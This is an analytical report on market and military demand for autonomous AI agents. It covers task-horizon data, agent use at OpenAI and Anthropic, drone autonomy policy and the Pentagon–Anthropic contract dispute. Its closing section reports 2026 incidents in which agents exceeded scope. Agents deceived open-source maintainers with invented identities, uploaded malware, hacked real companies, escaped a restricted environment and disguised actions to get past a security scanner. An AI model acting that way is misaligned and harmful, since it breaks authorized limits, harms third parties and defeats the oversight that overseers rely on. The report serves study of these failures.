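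Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR relies on a small, biased sample of people and on contrived tasks, few of which involve other agents or scarce resources. METR accepts much of the criticism of the tasks. They are self-contained and well specified, and a computer can score them. These features are sensible for measuring skill, but they make the task horizon a poor guide to how an agent handles wishes that nobody wrote down.

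### Agents at work inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published figures on agents doing its own research, which is much messier than METR's tasks. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But OpenAI also acknowledged that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention.

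A November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated that between March and October the success rate of agents working on their own rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of jobs writing the software that serves models to users. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) notes that OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. This could bias the trend in either direction, depending on whether they now delegate easier or harder work.

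Fitting METR's type of curve to these figures, with the geometric midpoint of each range (2.8 and 5.7 hours) as the task length, allows a rough comparison with METR's results. The 50 percent horizon in October is about 2.2 hours, compared with METR's estimate of a working week for GPT-6 Astra. It was about 50 minutes in March, so it doubled roughly every five months. The 80 percent horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80 percent values lie well outside the measured range. Still, the 80 percent values agree with a more detailed analysis by the technology writer Ramez Naam. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* adjusts for unclear or impossible tasks and puts the 80 percent horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

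Naam concludes that the charts badly overstate what agents can do in practice. Part of the gap comes from how people measure task length. METR times people who are new to the project, whereas a researcher who knows the code might do the same job in as little as a tenth of the time. The same performance could therefore appear as a much shorter horizon on OpenAI's scale. But this difference in measurement cannot explain why the 80 percent horizon grew so slowly. Agents are getting better at difficult jobs faster than they are becoming dependable at easy ones, and buyers need dependability before they give up supervision.

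OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily anyway. In October each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent time per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, and two-thirds of them had at least four agents running at once at peak times. If a working day is eight hours, a researcher who spent all eight watching agents could give each hour of agent work only about 10 minutes of attention. The number of actions between checks can therefore grow because one person has more agents to supervise, even if no agent becomes more reliable or works longer. RAND's two-world model leaves out this middle case, in which machines do much of the work and people check it.

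An unreliable agent can still be worth using. Suppose a researcher's time is worth $150 an hour and a task would take three hours. The agent costs $20 to run, succeeds 46 percent of the time, and leaves work that takes 20 minutes to check. On average it saves 0.46 × $450 = $207 and costs $70 ($20 to run and $50 in checking time), for a gain of $137. But if one task in twenty comes back with a hidden mistake that costs $3,000 to fix, the average loss of $150 per task exceeds the gain. At OpenAI, agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished may need substantial correction, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026).

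### What the money shows

OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled to a full year) rose from about $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025. Press reports put it above $40 billion in August 2026. Anthropic's rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $14 billion in February 2026. Reuters, citing one source, reported that it had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

These totals include chat as well as agents. In February 2026 Anthropic put Claude Code's annualized revenue at more than $2.5 billion, about 18 percent of the company's total. Agents probably accounted for more than that, because other companies build agents on Anthropic's models and their payments count as ordinary sales of model access. At OpenAI, about 70 percent of recurring revenue in late 2025 came from consumers' ChatGPT subscriptions, which also included access to agents. Customers were clearly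 spending billions on agents by early 2026, but chat was still a very large business.

Spending on agents is also a poor measure of demand for autonomy, because someone who approves every command in Claude Code pays the same rates as someone who approves none. Sellers have a reason to encourage long runs, since they often charge by the token (a short piece of text that the model reads or writes), and an agent that works all night uses a lot of them. Competition limits this incentive. OpenAI advertised GPT-6.2 Astra in November by claiming that it scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at about 5 percent of the cost per task. OpenAI also claimed that the model did better than its predecessor on another test while writing 22 percent fewer tokens. Customers evidently care about the price of a completed job, and a model that takes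 fewer steps can lower it.

METR has tried to measure this directly with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent stops being cheaper than a person for the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1 percent gain in speed. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run and found expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The two best models improved the speed by about 1 and 1.5 percent, while the apparent gains of two older ones were noise. On this task, agents were good value for small improvements but not for large ones. The trial covered only one task, its estimate of human costs is very uncertain, and stronger models have since appeared.

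Evidence from whole companies is mixed. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 40 percent of large firms were scaling up their use of agents, but the share of firms reporting that AI had any effect on profit stayed at 37 percent. In the Census Bureau's survey, the share of US firms using AI of any kind rose only from 18 to 22 percent over about eight months. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) estimated that AI had increased coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads. AI had made writing code much easier, but not the other work needed to make a product that people want.

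The profit figure is weaker evidence against competitive pressure than it seems. If every firm in an industry cuts costs with agents, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers, leaving profits unchanged. A firm that refused to use agents would still be at a disadvantage. Flat profits could also mean that agents save little, and the survey cannot show which explanation is right.

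Buyers may also misjudge how much AI tools help them. In a METR trial in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks where they could use AI tools, yet afterwards believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. Those tools are now long out of date, so the trial is weak evidence about current agents, but it is a reason to be careful with surveys. For instance, when OpenAI's researchers were asked how much of their team's computing power they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30 percent. That suggests the agents are very useful to them, but the trade was hypothetical, and the researchers work for the company that sells the agents and don't pay the bill themselves.

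Investors also add pressure. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to have the longest task horizons, and that Wall Street follows METR's chart closely. A company that wants to raise money may therefore train for longer tasks before customers have much use for them.

### How much autonomy users grant

Anthropic's study of autonomy in practice, which the first section used for its definitions, provides the best evidence on what customers do with their agents. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. It rose fairly smoothly, without jumps when new models came out, so growing trust or more ambitious requests probably contributed along with better models.

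An agent might need only 45 minutes for a job that takes a person five hours, so the gap between 45 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's task horizon of about five hours does not show that users are holding back.

New users let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while those who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action (being "in the loop") to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed (being "on the loop"). On complex tasks, Claude also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, which suggests that customers will tolerate an agent that asks questions.

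Anthropic also examined actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. It estimated that about 73 percent involved a human in some way and that 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. These estimates are uncertain because Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions and could not see every safeguard its customers had. They describe early 2026, and use has grown greatly since. Still, they are consistent with a cautious market in which people first stop requiring approval for actions they can undo.

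### Autonomy or finished work

Shahidi and colleagues describe the demand for agents as "derived demand", meaning that people use an agent only for its result, such as a list of gas grill prices, and not because they enjoy the process. They expect people to use agents either to make better decisions or to make decisions that are about as good, or somewhat worse, with much less effort. Agents may also make it worthwhile to do jobs that nobody would have paid a person to do, such as watching a market for months in case a better offer appears.

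Evidence from sales and use supports the view that customers want finished work at a lower cost, and accept autonomy where supervision would use up the savings. A better test would offer them two agents with the same price and success rate, one of which asked fewer questions, and measure how much more they would pay for that one. Without such a test, it is hard to separate demand for autonomy from demand for better models, because the models that need less help also do better work.

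A company that wants autonomy only to cut costs can still give an agent a lot of it, because it will remove a check as soon as the check costs more than the mistakes it prevents. How far it goes depends heavily on whether it has to pay for those mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The sum was only a few hundred dollars, but the principle matters more for an agent that can sign contracts or move money. In 2025 several large US insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related losses from some business policies. Firms that cannot insure against an agent's mistakes have a reason to keep a person approving its riskier actions. Liability gives them much less reason to do so when the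 people harmed are unlikely to notice or sue.

Unreliability limits autonomy more broadly, though its effect varies by task. Shahidi and colleagues compare selling a house with buying one. A seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer may care about dozens of things, from the commute to the shape of the rooms. The researchers expect people to adopt agents sooner for tasks where preferences are simple, because small errors in describing complicated preferences can add up. Software repair resembles selling a house, since the customer can state much of the aim as a set of tests. Customers have therefore given agents the most freedom in work where the agent needs to learn relatively little about what they value. Developers are now selling the same kind of agent for valuing companies and drafting investment memos, where much of the work is deciding what the client would consider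 important.

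## From 2023: what armed forces ask for

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. She wanted them to offset China's greater numbers of ships, missiles and people. Omohundro's military argument, ten years earlier, had been mostly about speed. Armed forces also want machines that keep working when an enemy jams the radio link to their operators. One drone can serve all three purposes, but the length of time it runs unsupervised differs greatly between them.

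### How long the machine is on its own

Missile defence depends most on speed. At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, described a planned space-based interceptor. He hoped it could hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before the missile separates into decoys and several munitions, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication. Such an interceptor may have to fire without human approval, but the whole engagement would last at most 90 seconds.

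Jamming can cut a machine off from its operator for seconds or for hours. If the enemy jams only the last kilometre before the target, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour is cut off for 36 seconds. If the same drone loses contact at the start of a 500-kilometre flight, it is cut off for five hours. Underwater vehicles can be out of contact for days even without jamming, because radio waves hardly travel through seawater. Michael told the senators that the US also wanted autonomous machines to look for mines in the Strait of Hormuz, which is slow work that can involve similarly long periods out of contact.

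An operator who controls many drones can give little attention to each, a problem OpenAI's researchers also have. With 20 drones, the operator has an average of only three minutes an hour for each, even if the radio works perfectly and nothing is urgent. Anduril, a US arms maker, advertises "teams of low-cost autonomous systems under the command of a single human operator".

The military case for long unattended runs therefore rests on long missions out of contact and a shortage of operators. A long run may still require few judgements about what people want. A mine-hunting vehicle might spend three days deciding whether objects on the seabed are mines, and its likely mistakes are misidentifications. A supply boat, like the billing agent in the first section, may have to judge what people want more often. The US Army plans to speed up the fielding of autonomous resupply boats by fiscal year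 2028, according to the National Law Review. In two days out of contact, such a boat could meet a fishing fleet, people in the water or a harbour under fire. Its orders will not cover every case, so it may have to infer whether the commander would rather lose time, the cargo or the boat.

### Drones that strike without a link

Russia and Ukraine jam each other's drones heavily, and both have tried software that finishes an attack after the link to the operator fails. The strongest claim of full autonomy concerns the V2U, a Russian loitering munition (a drone that searches for a target and then crashes into it). Ukrainian intelligence described it as autonomous after Russia deployed it in February 2025. It can reportedly find, choose and attack a target without an operator at any stage, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The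 claim is unconfirmed and comes from Russia's enemy. A captured drone's camera and processor can show what it was able to do, but they may not show whether it chose its own target on a particular flight.

People played a larger part in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's best-known long-range drone attack. In June 2025, quadcopters struck airfields deep inside Russia. Operators picked the final groups of targets on their screens. If a drone then lost its signal, its software could correct the flight path, identify and rank targets in the camera image, and detonate the drone on impact. It is unclear how many of the strikes relied on this software.

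An earlier case in Libya is also unresolved. UN experts reported in 2021 that forces there may have attacked convoys and retreating fighters with the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, while it had no data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone was fully autonomous. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a person controls the drone throughout a strike.

For short attacks, armed forces can counter jamming with a better control link instead of a more autonomous drone. Since 2024 both sides in Ukraine have flown drones that unroll a thin optical fibre behind them. Radio jammers cannot block the signal in the fibre, so the operator keeps control and a clear picture until impact. The fibre adds weight, can snag and limits the drone's range, so it does not help on flights of hundreds of kilometres.

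### What US rules permit

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, allows them but requires senior officials to review most of them before development begins and again before troops receive them. Some weapons are exempt, such as supervised defences against missiles. The January 2023 revision kept these reviews, set up a working group to support them and added the department's ethical principles for AI. Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the US does not currently authorize any fully autonomous offensive weapon, but notes that the Pentagon has not directly denied deploying one. Officials could approve such a weapon through the existing reviews without changing the rules.

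The directive still counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if its operator has selected "specific target groups" instead of individual targets. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and the directive does not make clear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one.

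The swarm's instructions about the tanks have the same kind of gap that a commercial agent's instructions can have. A commander who wanted to protect a bridge may not care about tanks that have fled, while one who wanted to wear down the enemy's armour probably would, yet both might have given the same order. Better value learning could help the swarm tell these cases apart, but so could a simpler rule that approval lapses once the formation breaks up.

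Sometimes only policy keeps a person in the loop. Anduril markets its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, but in a 2023 interview its chief executive described operators making the final decision on each attack. If both descriptions are accurate, the drones can already operate with more autonomy than their users allow. An army that was losing a battle could quickly drop the approval step without new research.

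In a June 2026 memorandum, the White House told the government to "responsibly accelerate the use of AI across intelligence and warfighting domains" and gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. Michael had told the Senate in May that the directive "absolutely needs updating", citing adversaries' abilities and lessons from the war with Iran. He expected the policy to distinguish between levels of risk and to change more often. The 90 days ended in September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon finished on time.

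### What Congress has paid for

Replicator missed its target. Press accounts put deliveries by August 2025 in the hundreds rather than the thousands. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group then took over the work, with $225 million for fiscal year 2026. For 2027 the Trump administration asked for about $55 billion, roughly 240 times as much.

The request shows how badly the Pentagon wants cheap drones, but it is weaker evidence that the Pentagon wants autonomous ones. Much of the money would go to producing drones, and a drone costs about the same to build whether or not a person has to approve its attacks.

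As of November 2026, Congress had granted none of the increase.

| Proposal or law | Money for the group in fiscal 2027 | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Administration's request | About $55 billion | Not enacted |
| House committee's bill | $1 billion | Awaiting a vote in the House |
| Senate committee's bill | An additional $3 billion | Released by the committee |
| Stopgap funding law | 2026 levels, with no new programmes | In force until 11 December |

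The House figure comes from MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill* and the Senate figure from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. Even $1 billion would be more than four times the 2026 budget, though it would be a small fraction of the request.

MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* explains that the administration had put $53.6 billion for drones in a separate $350 billion package. It wanted to pass the package through budget reconciliation, which requires only a simple majority in the Senate. But the House's budget resolution left room for just $60 billion in additional defence spending, and the Senate had not adopted a resolution, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in November and take control on 3 January 2027. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National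 Security Outlook* (2026) warns of a growing risk that the Pentagon will spend the whole year on stopgap funding.

Congress objected mainly to the method of funding. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* says that progress on drones and other priorities needs steady annual budgets and cannot come from "one-time infusions of cash alone". Smith (2026) reports in *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* that Michael said in June the department would consider giving up some expensive conventional systems to fund drones if the package failed. The failure of the $55 billion request would therefore not mean that demand had disappeared.

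### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots across the armed forces. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that the lesson from Ukraine was the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt", not the superiority of one type of drone. A planning team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command.

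The team's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, set out its deadlines in a memo of 30 November. They plan to send President Trump their choice of commander by 7 January and to have the command in initial operation by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The memo describes a mission to rapidly build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to win "the cost exchange", which means making attacks cheaper for the US than for its enemy. This mission requires building and adapting drones quickly, but it does not require the drones to make decisions faster than people.

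The command does not yet exist in law. Vincent reports that it needs authorization from Congress. The National Law Review argues that the president can create it under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, although the Senate must confirm the commander and the command's special budget powers may need legislation. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a similar Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command in its annual defence policy bill, but the full Senate has not taken up the bill. West and Strasiser wrote that Hegseth could delegate his existing powers if Congress passes no law.

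### China's stated aims

Chinese official documents describe similar interests. The government's 2017 plan for AI called for using it in command decisions, military simulations and weapons. Its 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon. At the 2022 Communist Party congress, Xi Jinping called for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities".

These statements of intent do not establish what Chinese weapons can do without an operator. In September 2025 the Chinese armed forces paraded uncrewed aircraft and large underwater vehicles through Beijing, but spectators could not tell how much the machines could do alone either.

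China has also told the UN that it supports a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which it defines very narrowly. In a 2018 paper, its diplomats wrote that the basic features of such a weapon include being impossible to stop once started and being able to learn to do things people did not expect. A drone that picks its own targets but accepts an order to return might fall outside this definition. China could therefore support the ban and still build most of the weapons that other countries worry about.

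American officials cite China when they ask for drones, and Chinese officials can now cite the planned US command. This pressure can grow even if each side overestimates the other, because planners have to act on what they think their rival may have.

### Software agents for command staffs

Before a commander orders an attack, staff officers collect reports, work out what they mean and prepare options. The Pentagon is giving part of this work to AI agents through Agent Network, a programme it announced in June 2026. The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems for anything that may call for action and turn what they find into structured options. The commander decides whether to attack and which option to use. *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) reports the Pentagon's claim that the agents can produce these options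 within seconds, though the system still had to go through testing when the Pentagon made that claim.

Thunderforge, which the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced in March 2025, deals with slower decisions, such as how to plan a campaign or move supplies across a region. Scale AI is the lead contractor, working with Anduril and Microsoft, and the US commands for Europe and the Pacific were to use the system first. As its developers describe it, staff officers give the system a plan, and agents look for weaknesses in areas such as logistics and intelligence. The officers can test alternatives in simulations and revise the plan before a commander approves it.

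Scale AI's marketing goes further, using the term "agentic warfare" for systems that would "plan, test, and execute, multi-step actions" and promising commanders a "decision advantage". It gives no measured results to support either phrase. Just Security notes that it is unclear where such systems would fall under Directive 3000.09, which classifies weapons rather than the software that advises their users.

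Agent Network is a tool AI when it presents the options, because a person decides whether to strike. Before that, its agents may work for hours without anyone approving what they search for or discard. The main danger is that a good option never reaches the commander. Agents that overvalue quick results might offer three ways to strike a building now and leave out waiting until the school next door is empty. The commander can reject all three, but may not notice that waiting was an option. It therefore matters that the agents learn what the commander cares about, even when they cannot attack anything.

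The commander's check can also weaken without disappearing. Suppose a staff used to bring a commander three possible targets an hour, which left 20 minutes for each. If agents bring 30 an hour, the commander has two minutes for each. The commander still checks each one, but will probably catch fewer mistakes.

### Whether this demand reaches developers of general models

Small, specialized programs can handle most of a drone's navigation and target recognition, so spending on drones puts little direct pressure on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Spending on software for command staffs puts more direct pressure on them, because reading reports and writing plans suits the same language models that businesses use.

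Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the department was already using Claude extensively for work such as intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) Press reports have also described military staff using Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence and helps staff manage targets. Claude's contribution to any particular strike remains unconfirmed.

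The money involved is small for the developers. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The full $200 million, spent in a single year, would equal about 1.4 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue as of February 2026. The armed forces are mostly adapting models that commercial customers have paid for. That could change, since the stalled $350 billion package also contains $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure.

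### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon has put more pressure on developers through its contract terms than through its spending. Anthropic's contract barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Fortune (2026) reports that the company also banned the use of Claude in "lethal" or "kinetic" military applications. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses".

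On 26 February 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to this demand, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026). Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The next day Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which would allow the Pentagon to exclude its products from defence contracts. He formally did so on 3 March.

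Michael defended the decision at the May hearing. He said Anthropic's written terms ruled out uses the Pentagon wanted to develop, including battlefield management and directing interceptions. He also complained that the company had questioned the use of its software in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Michael, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had accepted the Pentagon's terms. Michael is a party to the dispute, but his account fits step 2 of the argument, in which a developer that declines loses contracts to others that accept.

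Courts have since disagreed about the designation, partly because Hegseth relied on two different laws. On 27 August a federal district court in California rejected his use of the first, which concerns the risk that an adversary will compromise a system. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second, which covers risks from "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The dissenting judge thought the second law also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

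The majority's reasoning bears directly on value learning because the judges accepted that Anthropic's training could make Claude limit military operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivery. The government's evidence included a case in which Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Officials feared that a refusal during combat could lead to deaths, and the court found that fear reasonable.

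A model may understand what a commander wants and still refuse because its developer trained it to respect other limits. The Pentagon regards such a refusal as a product defect. Military buyers therefore have a reason to pay for narrow value learning about the commander's aims, but not for models that also give weight to what the developer or the public wants. Models that were better at inferring what users want would not have settled the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, because the two sides understood each other's wishes and disagreed about whose should prevail.

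In this dispute, the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on an existing model, not an agent that could run for longer. Meeting that demand did not require anyone to build a more autonomous model. The case is good evidence that a large buyer can punish a developer for refusing to loosen limits, but weaker evidence that military demand makes developers train agents for longer runs.

The government was divided. According to The Cipher Brief, news reports in May described the White House overruling the Pentagon on the National Security Agency's contract with Anthropic. The revised contract dropped the "any lawful use" language and restricted the use of Anthropic's tools on Americans' data. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials later pointed to the Pentagon's continuing interest in Claude Mythos and warned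 that the designation could discourage developers from adopting safeguards.

The case was still open in late November. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear it, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the September ruling let the Pentagon keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts, and the California injunction continued to block the broader designation.

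### Commanders also want predictability

A weapon that attacks the wrong target can kill the troops it is supposed to protect, so commanders have their own reasons to limit autonomy. West and Strasiser promised in an October letter that new systems would "not be declared ready on paper", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. The Pentagon will decide which ones to buy in quantity based on competitions, exercises and performance in combat. This should eliminate drones that often fail, but it is less likely to reveal rare mistakes, which are dangerous to discover in combat.

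The Pentagon is also cautious about coding agents, even though it wants software quickly and commercial customers often give these agents a lot of freedom. Since September 2026, its rules have required a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to any software function critical to safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

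Fast systems could also start or widen a war by accident. As an invented example, suppose two navies' automated defences meet 1,000 times during a crisis, and each meeting carries a one-in-1,000 chance that a system mistakes a harmless move for an attack and fires. The chance of at least one mistaken shot is about 63 percent, as with the agent's 1,000 actions in the first section. If people caught nine of every ten mistakes, the chance would fall to about 10 percent. Human review may also delay a necessary shot, but without it, the other side's system might return fire after a mistaken one before either government knew what had happened.

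RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong et al., 2020) describes a war game in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. One game is weak evidence of how often this would happen, but it suggests that an armed force could gain from slower systems if its opponent also slowed down, although neither would want to slow down alone.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed turning some of the Pentagon's restraints into law. Its draft would require autonomous weapons to let people supervise them, intervene, or shut them down, and to keep records of how they selected targets. It would also create a database of failures and near misses and ban the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In the same draft, the committee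 urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft relies on one office for testing, and the Pentagon wants to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

A requirement for human intervention is hard to meet when an enemy has jammed the link. Designers could partly replace it with limits fixed before launch, such as a small search area and a timer that disarms the weapon. With these limits, the weapon would also less often have to infer what its commander wants. They would be less suitable for the supply boat because it may need to leave its planned route to do its job.

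The draft was not law by mid-November. A Senate motion to begin debating the bill had failed in July, when it won 50 votes to 46 but needed 60, and the Senate had not returned to it. The House had passed its own version by four votes. Greenberg Traurig reported that committee staff were negotiating a compromise, which Congress would have to pass before 3 January 2027 or start again.

UN talks have moved even more slowly. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than a decade and were still debating a draft text and its definitions in 2025. The talks work by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. In 2023 the UN secretary-general called for a binding treaty by 2026, but Just Security concluded in mid-2026 that the talks had not achieved their main goals, partly because governments still disagreed about what counts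 as an autonomous weapon.

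## 2026: what long-running agents did outside their instructions

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government each disclosed that AI agents under their control had committed scope violations, which are actions outside what an agent's user or developer authorized. Some of the agents broke into real companies, and one tried to deceive real people. Most of these incidents happened in tests of hacking ability, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. The violations are relevant to step 4 of the argument, that mistakes about what people want do more harm in longer runs. But several of the agents overstepped for reasons other than such a mistake.

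### When nobody stated the limit

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what a capable attacker could do with new models. In July it gave agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network and ran it 122 times with seven models. The agents had open internet access to download tools. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that AISI had not told the agents what they must not do online.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of the runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It used several invented identities to press a maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent people files and messages meant to get them to run malicious code. It left public notes for other agents working on the same challenge, and some of those agents later reused its accounts.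 AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although in several cases only a person's alertness prevented it.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21 percent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (about 3 percent). These rates are less informative than they look, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort and later agents built on what it left behind.

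The missing instruction only partly explains this behavior. An employee sent to download software does not need a rule against inventing people to deceive a stranger, and AISI had not expected models with alignment training to need one either. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless, perhaps because it knew that people would object. But AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. The agent might have made the same edits if it thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise.

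### When the test did not match its description

Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs after OpenAI disclosed an attack by its agents in July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations in six of those runs, or about one in 23,500. The models' task was to find a piece of data hidden on a fictional network. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access and set no limit on where the models could look. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment.

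The three models involved behaved differently when they found signs that their targets were real. In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of its fictional target. It took credentials and accessed several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs, it eventually recognized that the company was real but continued the attack. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

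Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python packages. The software was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computer's clock showed 2026.

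The third model, which Anthropic had not released, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the target was real, and it stopped.

Mythos 5 seems to have known what people wanted but wrongly believed it was in a simulation. Better value learning would not have corrected that belief, but Mythos 5 could have been more cautious about acting on it. Suppose finding the data is worth 10 and attacking a real company is worth −1,000. For an agent that is 95 percent sure it is in a simulation, the expected value of going ahead is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5. It would have to be about 99 percent sure before the attack was worthwhile, and asking somebody would have taken very little effort.

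Opus 4.7's behavior is harder to excuse. No instruction forbade it to attack a real company, but Anthropic obviously would not have wanted it to. Either the model failed to infer this or the inference did not affect its actions.

### When the agents had a limit and broke it

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which some employees were allowed to use under monitoring. The model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions asked for entries on the public site GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions, and spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment so it could post to GitHub.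 Earlier models had given up at that point.

The harm was slight. OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

The word "only" made clear which of the two instructions to follow, and the blocked connection was further evidence of what OpenAI wanted, so this is hard to explain as an honest mistake. In Milli's approach to value learning, an agent can learn from such a block much as it would from a user's interruption, but this model treated the block as an obstacle.

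Forgotten instructions may have caused some of these problems. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that training them to remember kept them within bounds for longer. Forgetting cannot explain another incident, in which the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its problem. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised its actions and told the user it was doing this to get past the scanner. OpenAI does not say how many runs went wrong.

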